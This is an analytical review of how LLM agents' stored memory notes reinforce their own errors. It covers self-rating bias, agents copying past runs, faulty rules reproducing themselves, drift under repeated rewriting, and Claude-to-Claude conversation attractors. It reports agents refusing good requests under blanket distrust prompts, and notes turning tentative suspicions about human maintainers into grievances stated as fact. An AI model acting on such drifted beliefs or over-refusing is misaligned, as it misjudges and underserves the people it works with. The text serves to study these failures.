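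Familiar wording could affect an agent even when no heading labels a note as its own. Suppose an agent's context contains its note that "outside patches go unread here", in its usual wording, alongside detailed comments in the maintainer's style. If familiar text also seems more credible, the agent would check the note less and give the comments too little weight. Memory consolidation would give the same advantage to claims by users and colleagues, because a model rewrites those in its own words too. But the judges were rating quality, and a model can rate a sentence highly without believing it. A direct test would have another model paraphrase the note, keeping the claim and any hedge, and measure whether the agent checks the new version more often.

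Shared mistakes are a larger concern than recognition. A new session of the same model has the same weights, so it is likely to find a wrong conclusion convincing for the same reasons the earlier session did. Suppose a model, on rereading its notes, endorses 95% of the correct ones and 86% of the wrong ones. Its approval then multiplies the odds that a note is correct by only 95/86, or about 1.1. An agent that writes "reviewed and confirmed" beside its old note adds very little evidence, even if it has no bias towards its own text.

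### When a newer model inherits the notes

When a developer upgrades an agent to a newer model, the memory usually stays. The new model may not share the old model's mistakes, so its review can be more useful than another reading by the old one. However, the family bias reported by Spiliopoulou suggests that a new model from the same company may rate the notes somewhat too highly, perhaps because models with similar training write in similar ways. The wording would probably be less familiar to a model from another company, which might check the notes more.

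If the file is still headed "your notes", the new model could give them the same small bonus, since Chae's judges responded to false labels just as they did to true ones. Crediting the notes to "an earlier model" would be accurate and might lower the new model's trust. Some extra caution is reasonable if the older model was weaker, but it would apply to correct and incorrect notes alike, much like Kwon's warning that stored information was unreliable.

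Naming the model that wrote a note could lead the reader to judge the note by that model's reputation, which doesn't establish whether the note is right. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment in which the label "Claude" raised judges' scores and "Gemini" lowered them, and the models in Bai's study associated good writing with GPT and Claude.

A newer model also needs something to check the notes against, such as the exit code that the Claude Code summary left out. Keeping the original record alongside each note would let the newer model use its greater ability to check the note, however it regards the author.

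## How a stored mistake produces the evidence that keeps it alive

A newer model can check an old note against the original record only if the record contains something that could contradict it. Often it doesn't, because an agent's notes affect what it does, which determines what goes into the record. *Belief Memory* gives the example of an agent that calls an online service, API X, gets several timeouts and stores "API X failed". The service may only have been limiting traffic for a few minutes, but the agent now avoids it. Later logs therefore contain no successful calls, and a model that checks the note against the full record finds only the original timeouts. The paper calls this self-reinforcing error.

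### How acting on a note changes the record

Suppose API X fails once in every ten calls, the agent calls it once per session, and a single failure is enough for the agent to write a note to avoid it. After 20 sessions, the chance that the agent has given up on API X is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The note lasts because the agent no longer makes the calls that would correct it. An agent that wrongly trusts a service tends to discover its mistake, because it keeps calling the service and sees it fail.

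Occasional retries help a great deal. If an agent with the note tries the API anyway with probability r in each session, and drops the note after a success, the long-run share of sessions that start with the note is:

share = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9r)

With no retries, the share is 100%. It falls to about 53% if the agent retries in one session out of ten, and to 18% if it retries in every other session.

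A note can also change the results that the agent does see. Suppose the agent that suspects a maintainer of not reading its patches starts to write shorter explanations. A maintainer who reads patches might reject 30% of those with a full explanation and 60% of those with a short one, while a maintainer who doesn't read them rejects 80% either way. A rejection is then 2.7 times as likely from a maintainer who doesn't read patches as from one who does if the explanation was full, but only 1.3 times as likely if it was short. Starting from the 31% suspicion in the earlier example, the next rejection of a patch with a short explanation should raise it to about 37%. An agent that overlooks the change in its explanations would raise it to 54%. Checking the log would confirm the rejection, but it would reveal the error only if the log also showed how the explanations had changed.

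### Rereading a note as if it were new evidence

An agent's confidence can rise even when nothing new has happened. Suppose it holds a claim at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3, and rereads its note in five later sessions. Suppose it also treats each reading as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning evidence that is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each reading then multiplies the odds by 1.5:

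odds after n readings = (2/3) × 1.5ⁿ

| Times reread | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 40.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 77.1% | 83.5% |

The agent has learned nothing between readings. Rereading the note should leave its estimate unchanged (a likelihood ratio of 1), because the note would be there whether or not the claim was true. No single reading moves the estimate by more than 10 points, so someone comparing one session with the next might not notice much. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a ratio for memory entries. In the closest measurement, Kumaran found that Gemma's confidence rose when it could see its own answer, but only tested this within a single conversation.

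Memory software can also count the same evidence twice. H-Mem requires two source events before it consolidates a memory, but if the session 2 log repeats a suspicion from session 1, the model doing the consolidation could count one event as two.

BeliefMem, the system that *Belief Memory* proposes, is open to the same mistake. It stores competing explanations side by side, such as "API X is down" and "API X is limiting traffic", and gives each its own probability. The agent sees them together, so it still has a reason to try the service again. When an observation supports an explanation, the software updates its probability p as follows, and never lets it go above 0.99:

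p′ = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − Δ)

Here Δ is the strength of the new evidence, from 0 to 1. If five session logs each mention that the agent avoided API X because it had failed, and the software counts each log as weak support with Δ = 0.2, the probability that the service is down rises from 40% to 80%. The formula assumes that observations are independent, but a log that repeats an old note is not an independent observation. An observation that supports a rival explanation cuts the probability to 25%, whether that probability was based on two earlier observations or thirty.

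BeliefMem had the best average scores on ALFWorld and on a test of questions about long conversations. Those averages show that the stored probabilities are useful, but they don't measure how often the probabilities lead an agent to test something it has been avoiding.

### Agents that copy the runs they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied the loop in three agents, which ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the software retrieves one to four similar past tasks with the agent's answers and adds them to the prompt as examples. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new answer resembled the old answer. The researchers call this experience-following, and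 they also found it when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 ran the driving agent.

Following old answers helps if they were right. The researchers started each agent with 100 or 180 examples and compared four policies for adding the agent's own runs to those examples. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

| Runs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
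| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run made two of the agents worse than storing none. In the hospital task, accuracy more than doubled when the software stored only the runs in which the agent declared the task finished, instead of every run. This filter helped even though more than half of the runs it kept must have been wrong, since it kept nearly 1,800 and the agent solved only about 750 tasks.

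To measure how much the stored errors hurt performance, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a copy that retrieved the same past tasks, but with the correct path in place of the agent's own answer. Any difference in performance therefore came from mistakes in the stored answers. The copy did better from the start, and the gap kept widening when the software stored every run or used a model to filter them. When the software stored only runs close to the correct path, the agent caught up and slightly overtook the copy after about 2,000 tasks.

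The comparison shows that stored errors hurt later answers, but it is weaker evidence that they compound by leading to further errors. Compounding would widen the gap, but the gap could also have widened if each stored error did the same harm every time, because the driving agent's memory began with correct examples that its own runs gradually outnumbered.

Filtering runs when they arrive doesn't catch everything, because some runs that look correct make poor or even misleading examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) report this in the conference version of the paper, and add that results on later tasks can serve as free labels for the quality of a stored run. The 2025 version tested a policy that deleted a run if the tasks that used it as an example had gone badly on average over several uses. When results were judged against correct answers, deletion raised the hospital agent's score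 from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged the results instead, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge's mistakes now affected both which runs were stored and which were deleted.

### Old mistakes in new rules

Many agents store rules as well as records of past runs. Wang and colleagues describe how a mistake could pass from one rule to the next, and they call this error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule during a task, the software saves the run, and a model later uses that run to write a new rule with the same fault.

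Suppose a rule tells a household agent to search the cabinets for the microwave. The agent wastes a few steps each time but often succeeds anyway. A model that looks for what the saved successful runs have in common could then write a new rule, "start by checking the cabinets". Deleting the original rule would not remove the saved runs or any rules already derived from them.

Wang and colleagues split the chance of one round of reproduction into three parts:

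P = q × α × η

In the formula, q is the chance that at least one of the runs used to write a new rule was made with a suspect rule in the agent's context. Given such a run, α is the chance that the new rule is also suspect, and η is the chance that the software then stores that suspect rule. Software could bring q to zero by ignoring runs made under suspect rules, or η to zero by rejecting suspect rules before storing them. Wang and colleagues stress that α is not a growth rate and that the formula does not make amplification inevitable.

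The main experiment compared four kinds of memory: past runs, rules written from them, both together, and a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores only the runs. When past results suggest that guidance will help with the task at hand, a model writes it from the runs, and the software discards it afterwards. Three open-weight models each went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then a test on unseen tasks with the memory frozen. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated school science experiments).

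Agents succeeded on 59.9% of tasks with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with past runs alone, 49.3% with both past runs and rules, and 49.0% with rules alone, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Adding rules to past runs lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld was an exception, where past runs and rules together scored highest.

Anti-Persistence's lead comes partly from choosing what kind of guidance to write for each task, not only from discarding the guidance afterward. To isolate the effect of discarding, Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Persistence with a version that wrote guidance the same way but stored it for later tasks.

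| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing the guidance eliminated the gain from memory for Llama, the weaker model, and reduced it for Qwen.

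A stored rule can do harm when the agent applies it to the wrong task, even if no mistake is copied into a new rule. To look for copying, Wang and colleagues traced which rules were in the agent's context during the runs that produced each new rule. They flagged a rule if test tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely than other rules to be flagged. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

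This is an association, as Wang and colleagues say. If the software retrieves certain rules mainly for hard tasks, those rules and any rules written from those tasks will look harmful, even if every one of them is sound. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes for this comparison and did not recheck the totals against the underlying logs.

A controlled test gives a sense of how much a wrong rule hurts on first use. Qwen attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task, which could easily be chance. If that is typical, most of the damage from stored rules would have to build up over many tasks or come from correct rules that are badly applied.

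Another test suggests that the rules were badly applied. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 vet each new rule before storage, which raised the success rate of a rules-only memory on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. When they added the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They had no estimate of the variation between runs for either result.

### Notes that get worse although every source is correct

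The errors in Xiong's experiments came from the agents' own bad runs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, removed that source by giving the model that writes the notes only correct solutions. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. It then wrote notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, updating the notes after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only 52.6% of the set.

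Zhang and colleagues report this result inconsistently. In their abstract, GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of the puzzles, but in the main text it solves 54% and fails on 46%. The chart shows 10 of 19 puzzles solved, which agrees with the main text. When GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it kept solving every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes.

Picking puzzles because a model has just solved them exaggerates any later drop, since some of those successes were lucky. In a larger repeat, GPT-5.4 solved each of 33 puzzles at least once over ten runs without memory, but averaged only 58.5% per run. With notes, it averaged 55.1% after one round, which is within the normal variation between runs, and 38.5% after ten. So the loss from repeated updating was about 20 percentage points, not 46.

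Since the solutions were correct, the damage must have come from writing the notes. Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its notes on ARC-AGI puzzles, to find out which part of the writing was responsible.

| What the update step could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| See and rewrite its earlier notes | 43.2% |
| See its earlier notes, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
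| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting notes in place is the most damaging single step, but another comparison bears more directly on self-conditioning. In two conditions, the model read the same solutions in the same order and could only add notes. Its accuracy was 70.0% when it couldn't see its earlier notes and 50.0% when it could. That 20-point drop is about three times the drop from letting it rewrite them. The model may have built new notes on earlier mistakes, as the researchers suspect. Or it may have left out useful details because an older note seemed to cover them already, which would also lower accuracy but wouldn't be a case of a mistake reinforcing itself.

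In one WebShop memory, a stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying a product, much like the stuck agent in Sinha's examples. Deleting that workflow raised the agent's success rate. On the same benchmark, the success rate with one method of writing workflows fell from 64% after 8 examples to 20% after 128, which was no better than an agent without memory.

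Newer models that managed their own notes also improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its starting score. A peak in noisy scores is partly luck, so some decline after it is expected, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below where they started.

Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the loss in accuracy, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by fewer than four points. An automatic search for better prompts recovered part of the loss by instructing the model to distrust its memory. The same kind of blanket warning made Kwon's agents refuse good requests along with bad ones.

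### Keeping the original runs

Zhang's and Wang's results both favour keeping the raw runs over keeping only a model's conclusions from them. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the raw runs in its context, and 58% to 85% with notes from three published methods. When Zhang and colleagues let models decide whether to keep a solution or summarise it, the models filled the space for raw solutions and wrote few summaries. These models generally did better than models that had to summarise at every step. Notes sometimes worked better than raw runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% on AppWorld with one note-writing method, compared with 66% with all the raw runs.

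Xiong's agents stored raw runs too, and storing all of them made two agents worse. The results probably differ because Xiong's software presented past answers as examples to follow, without marking which ones had failed. In Zhang's clearest tests, the runs came from expert demonstrations or correct solutions. Wang's software saved the outcome with each run, so the agent could use a failed run as a warning. If this is right, a raw record protects an agent from its own mistakes only when it includes the outcome.

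Raw records don't break the loop entirely, because the software keeps runs that were shaped by guidance it has since discarded. Raw records also grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues don't regard them as a permanent substitute for summaries. They recommend summarising selectively and late, with the original runs still available. The periodic rebuild in Cerruti's permission experiments similarly uses the full history rather than the last summary.

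If an agent avoids something, it has no run to learn from, however complete its records are. Wang's software partly addresses this by picking a kind of guidance at random one time in ten, so a kind that did badly early on can be tried again. It doesn't do the same for actions an agent avoids because of its records, which are the ones an agent like the API X user would need to retry.

### Conclusions that no result can check

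All these experiments used tasks with a clear result, such as whether the agent bought the right product, and software could use that result to filter runs, delete bad ones or choose a kind of guidance. Beliefs about someone's motives can seldom be checked this way. In the patch example, the agent learns whether the maintainer accepted a patch, but not whether the maintainer read it.

Deleting notes that lead to bad results would not reliably remove false ones. Suppose a note says "outside patches go unread here, so keep explanations short", and software deletes any note whose last five uses went badly. If the maintainer rejects five patches in a row, the software deletes the note. That ends the loop, but the software would delete a correct note just as readily, because a maintainer who really doesn't read patches rejects them too. If the maintainer accepts most of the patches despite their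 short explanations, the note survives, even though a maintainer who accepts patches has probably been reading them.

A model could judge the note instead. In Xiong's experiments, all three agents did better when they stored only the runs that a model approved than when they stored everything, though the network agent barely improved. Deleting runs based on a model's judgement made the driving and network agents worse. A model would have even less evidence for judging a motive, since it would be reading the same log that the agent wrote.

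The agent can do better by looking for results that bear directly on the claim. Comments on particular lines of a patch are evidence that the maintainer read it, whether or not they accept it. The agent could also send its next patch with a full explanation, as if the note didn't exist. With the invented numbers above, it would learn twice as much about the maintainer from a rejection of that patch as from a rejection of a poorly explained one.

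## What notes turn into when they are rewritten many times

An agent's notes can change even when it gets no new evidence. Memory software rewrites them to save space, merge duplicates or refresh a summary, sometimes very often. The agent that lost track of its 64 files went through 138 compactions. Each rewrite starts from the previous version, so changes too small to matter individually can add up.

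### Chains, fixed points and cycles

In a transmission chain, each model output becomes the next input, as in the telephone game, where children whisper a message from one to the next. A fixed point is a text that the model returns unchanged, so the chain stays there. A cycle is a set of texts that the chain repeats in the same order. Either can be an attractor, which is a text, topic or attitude that chains move towards from many starting points. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. In the diagram, each letter stands for one version of a note.

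```
Chain            note 0 → model → note 1 → model → note 2 → ...
Fixed point      A → B → C → C → C → ...
Two-step cycle   A → B → C → D → C → D → ...
Basin of C       A → B → C      E → B → C      F → C
```

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced chains of this kind, called serial reproduction, in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. The stories became shorter and more conventional because people dropped or replaced unfamiliar details.

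### Why a chain can end at its readers' prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain should end if everyone in it reasons well. They studied how a language changes when each generation learns it from the one before. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing what the previous learner produced. It then picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the revised probabilities, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of a late learner holding a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

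An example with 1,000 separate chains and invented numbers shows why. Suppose the agents' prior probability that a maintainer ignores outside patches is 20%, and 5% of notes give the opposite impression from what their writers believed. If 200 agents are suspicious and 800 are not, they write 230 suspicious notes (190 from the suspicious agents and 40 by mistake) and 770 trusting ones. A reader of a suspicious note should put the probability at 190/230, or 83%, so 190 of those 230 readers become suspicious. About 10 of the other 770 do too, so the total is again 200 and the share stays at 20%.

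Only one share of suspicious agents stays the same from one step to the next. If all 1,000 agents start out suspicious, about 785 of their successors are suspicious after one step, 628 after two, and 235 after ten. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first learner's data is a single piece of information, while the prior affects every step.

The result requires all the learners to have the same prior and the same ways of learning and writing, to know how the data came about, and to see only what the previous learner produced. The chain also must not alternate strictly between hypotheses or contain a sink, a state it can enter but never leave. Agent memory often breaks these conditions. A model upgrade changes the learner, a log gives it more to read than the last note, and a deleted note is close to a sink because later rewrites have nothing to restore it from.

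The outcome also depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. If each one adopts the most probable hypothesis, the amount of information passed between them matters too. In the example, such agents would believe every note they read, and the suspicious share would drift to 50% from any start. If notes misled readers 25% of the time instead of 5%, a suspicious note would raise the probability that the suspicion is true to only 43%, so no reader would adopt it and it would disappear after one step.

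This process is usually called iterated learning. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment in which people learned a mathematical function from the previous participant's responses. The chains converged on the learners' own biases, as the theory predicts. It is less clear whether a language model has a prior of this kind. Griffiths and Kalish use the word broadly, for everything that affects how readily a learner arrives at a hypothesis. For a model that rewrites notes, this would include its training and the instructions in the rewriting prompt.

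### A simple model of repeated rewriting

The 1,000 chains follow a rule that also works without assuming Bayesian agents. Let x measure how suspicious a note is, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let μ be the level that the model's own habits favour, and λ the share of the distance from μ that survives one rewrite. The next version is then:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)μ

After n rewrites of a note that started at x₀, the value is:

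xₙ = μ + λⁿ(x₀ − μ)

In the example above, λ is about 0.73 and μ is 0.2. The table uses λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2 for two notes, one that starts completely suspicious and one that starts with no suspicion.

| Rewrites | Suspicious note | Trusting note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

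A single rewrite keeps most of the original note, but after about three, half of the difference between the note and the model's own tendency is gone. The original note's value appears only in the term multiplied by λⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the number of rewrites, n, grows. Eventually the notes reflect only the model's own tendency.

### Models playing the telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured this tendency with a rule of the same form. They gave a model one of 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, and had it rephrase the text, continue it, or write a new one inspired by it. Each later call received only the previous output and the same instruction. They tested six models and ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, which gave 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. They scored every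 version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the score at step 50 from the score of the original text. If the line has slope s and intercept I, the attractor's position is I / (1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. All the slopes were between −1 and 1, so every combination had an attractor in this sense. In the simple model, s = λ⁵⁰, so an attractor of strength 0.5 would correspond to a λ of about 0.986, a loss of 1.4% per rewrite, which is too small to notice by comparing one version with the next.

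Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell to almost zero within a few steps. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. Open-ended tasks had stronger attractors than restrictive ones, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. A memory prompt that asks for lessons is more open-ended than one that asks for a shorter version, so the model's own tendencies should shape the notes sooner.

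Results after one step can be a poor guide to results after many. Texts from Mistral 7B were less toxic than those from Llama 3 8B after one step of the "take inspiration" task, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

A fitted line with a slope near zero means that the starting score no longer predicts the final one, but the final scores could still be widely scattered. The two Llama models often ended with either positive or negative texts and few in between, which suggests two basins of attraction rather than one. With two basins, the final text can still depend partly on the first, because the first text may determine which basin the chain enters.

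The toxicity result is also less reassuring about grievances. "The maintainer doesn't read patches" contains no rude words, so it would score near zero even before any rewriting. Rewriting could remove an insult from a note but keep the accusation.

### Paraphrases that take turns

Some chains of rewrites never settle on one text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the latest version. Each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier, though they had expected more variety with every round. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9, and most of the sentence around it switched back too.

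To measure the pattern, the researchers used d, the share of a text that has to change to turn it into another, and averaged it over versions two steps apart:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

A score of 1 means a perfect two-step cycle, in which the text alternates between two versions. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. The cycle arises because a sentence is usually a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so the model can return to the original as easily as it moved away from it. Over successive rounds, each version became easier to predict from the versions just before and after it. Translating a text back and forth gave a similar pattern, with a score of 0.87.

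The cycle persisted when the software picked one of four prompts at random in each round and when four different models took turns. It also persisted when the researchers raised the temperature, until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, but swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Part of this stability comes from the setup, because the software generated ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one. Wang and colleagues found weaker cycles when it passed on a random candidate instead.

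A cycle between two wordings does little harm if both mean the same thing. The models with the strongest cycles also tended to preserve meaning best. Many memory rewrites can't cycle like this, because they discard details that the next rewrite can't recover.

### Facts that change along the way

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured how repeated processing affects facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translated English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each English version into separate claims and calculated the share that the original document supported.

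On news articles, both models lost facts roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. In one Thai chain, the original story was about a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the round 10 version, a bus was fined. In the round 100 version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. In chains that mixed several languages and models, the original supported 5% to 8% of the claims after ten rounds and 4% after 100.

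Translation through Thai is a harsh test for small models from 2023 and 2024, and memory software rarely does it. The more relevant part of the study asked models to rephrase 30 news articles while preserving their full meaning. The share of supported claims still fell steadily and hadn't levelled off after 100 rounds. The measure may understate the damage to a note, because it checks whether the claims in the new text are true to the original but doesn't penalise omissions.

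The temperature and the prompt made a large difference. When Mohamed and colleagues set Llama's temperature almost to zero in the French chain, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, as it would if the chain had reached a fixed point. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy kept falling. Instructing the model not to add, omit or modify any details also preserved more facts than simply asking it to translate.

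### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The best-known attractor in a language model appeared in conversations rather than rewriting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes how researchers connected two copies of Claude and gave them almost no instructions beyond something like "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average.

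Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training. Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researcher who ran the conversations, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them followed the same path. The attractor also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. When the copies could end the conversation, they did after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual part began.

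In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander compares this to an image model that copies its own picture again and again and drifts towards a caricature. On this view, a slight tendency in each reply is enough to cause the drift, because the other copy shares the tendency and adds to it. The simple model describes this too, with μ far from where an ordinary conversation starts.

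But a conversation isn't a strict transmission chain, because each copy rereads the whole exchange and not only the last message. The earlier turns also act as examples to imitate, as the wrong totals did in Sinha's running sums. An agent that starts each session with a short note doesn't have those turns to imitate, so its notes would probably drift more slowly than the conversations did.

Later Claude models tend toward different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), gives the most common topic in 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 7* of the same summary.

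| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity (roughly, whether what they express is genuine) | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35% for Opus 4 is far below the 90% to 100% in its system card, probably because the earlier figure counted every conversation that explored consciousness and the later one counted only conversations mainly about it. According to *Overview*, another page of the summary, 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent loops about being unable to conclude, so the copies still got stuck, but in a different pattern. In an informal test described in *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a personal blog post,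 Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also each fell into a few patterns that were hard to leave, and the patterns differed between models.

Upgrading an agent's model can therefore change μ. Notes that had settled under one model may start to change again under the next, even though the maintainer is the same.

### Which way a grievance moves

Rewriting alone may remove an unusual grievance from an agent's notes. If a model tends to view maintainers charitably, a hostile note will lose its hostility within a few rewrites, whether or not the hostility was justified. The agent then appears to have changed its mind, but the change comes only from the model's tendency.

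The same process can create a grievance. If an agent is prompted to record warnings and problems to avoid when it rewrites its notes, and this raises μ to 0.7, a mild remark that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.64 after ten rewrites with no new rejection. Many agents running the same model and prompt would develop similar complaints about different maintainers, and a person comparing their notes might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. A model's trained character could similarly pull its notes toward good commitments.

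Each property of a note, such as its tone or its certainty, can also have its own attractor. Perez's chains lost their rude language, while many of the memory writers in Kwon's and Zhan's experiments turned second-hand or tentative claims into facts. A suspicion might therefore become both politer and more certain as it is rewritten. For example, "This maintainer may be insulting me by closing patches unread" could become "the maintainer doesn't read outside patches", which an agent is more likely to act on because it reads like ordinary project information.

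The simple model treats μ and λ as constants, and nobody has measured either for an agent's notes about people. The telephone-game and paraphrase experiments used language models from 2024 or earlier, and the texts did not affect the models' next task.

### What keeping the original changes

In a pure chain, the first text affects the tenth only through the versions in between. If the software keeps the original record and shows it to the model at every rewrite, the record has an effect each time, just as the model's tendency does. Let r be the level of suspicion that the record supports, and suppose each rewrite gives half its weight to the latest note:

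x′ = 0.5x + 0.3r + 0.2μ

Setting x′ equal to x gives the value at which the note settles:

x = 0.6r + 0.4μ

With μ = 0.2, a note ends at 0.62 if the record is full of patches closed within seconds (r = 0.9), and at 0.14 if it is full of detailed reviews (r = 0.1). Without the record, both notes would end at 0.2. Similarly, in later versions of the iterated-learning theory, the outcome reflects the world as well as the prior when learners' data also depends on the world.

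Software can go further by ignoring the latest note and writing a new one from the record each time, so that the model's tendency acts only once. With λ = 0.8, the note about the closed patches would be at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 whether it had been rewritten once or fifty times. This may be why writing notes from the full record worked so well in Cerruti's permission experiments and Zhang's puzzle tests.

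Keeping only the previous version of a note does not stop rewrites from cycling. When Wang's team showed each model the last two paraphrases and asked for one that differed from both, the two-step cycle became a three-step cycle.

The result also depends on which original the software keeps. If it keeps the agent's first note instead of the log, r is the suspicion in that note. A note that started at 1.0 would settle at 0.68 even if it rested on a single patch closed after two minutes, and the agent would reread its first guess at every rewrite. If the software keeps the log, each rewrite can take into account that there was only one patch.

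## What rereading and restating their own conclusions does to people

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what happens to people's beliefs when they write down their opinions, repeat them to others or go over old grievances. The findings involve three mechanisms. Commitment makes people stick to a position they have taken. In self-persuasion, people come to believe something by saying it or thinking about it. Rumination is repeatedly dwelling on a bad feeling and its causes without doing anything about them. These mechanisms depend on different conditions, so an agent reading its own notes could show one without the others.

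### Writing a judgement down

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), asked 101 psychology students which of three lines matched another line in length. The task was easy, but each student saw the answers of three supposed fellow participants. The experimenters controlled those answers and made them unanimously wrong in 24 of the 36 trials. In the anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. Some wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's.

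| What the student did first | Average number of errors copied from the others (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it after each trial | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and kept it until the end of the series | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

Only the student could know what had been on the pad, so its effect, a bit less than half of the drop, shows what commitment does without an audience. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with the unsigned sheet behaved as if someone might read it, because the writing stayed on the page. This is a guess, and each group had only 11 to 13 students.

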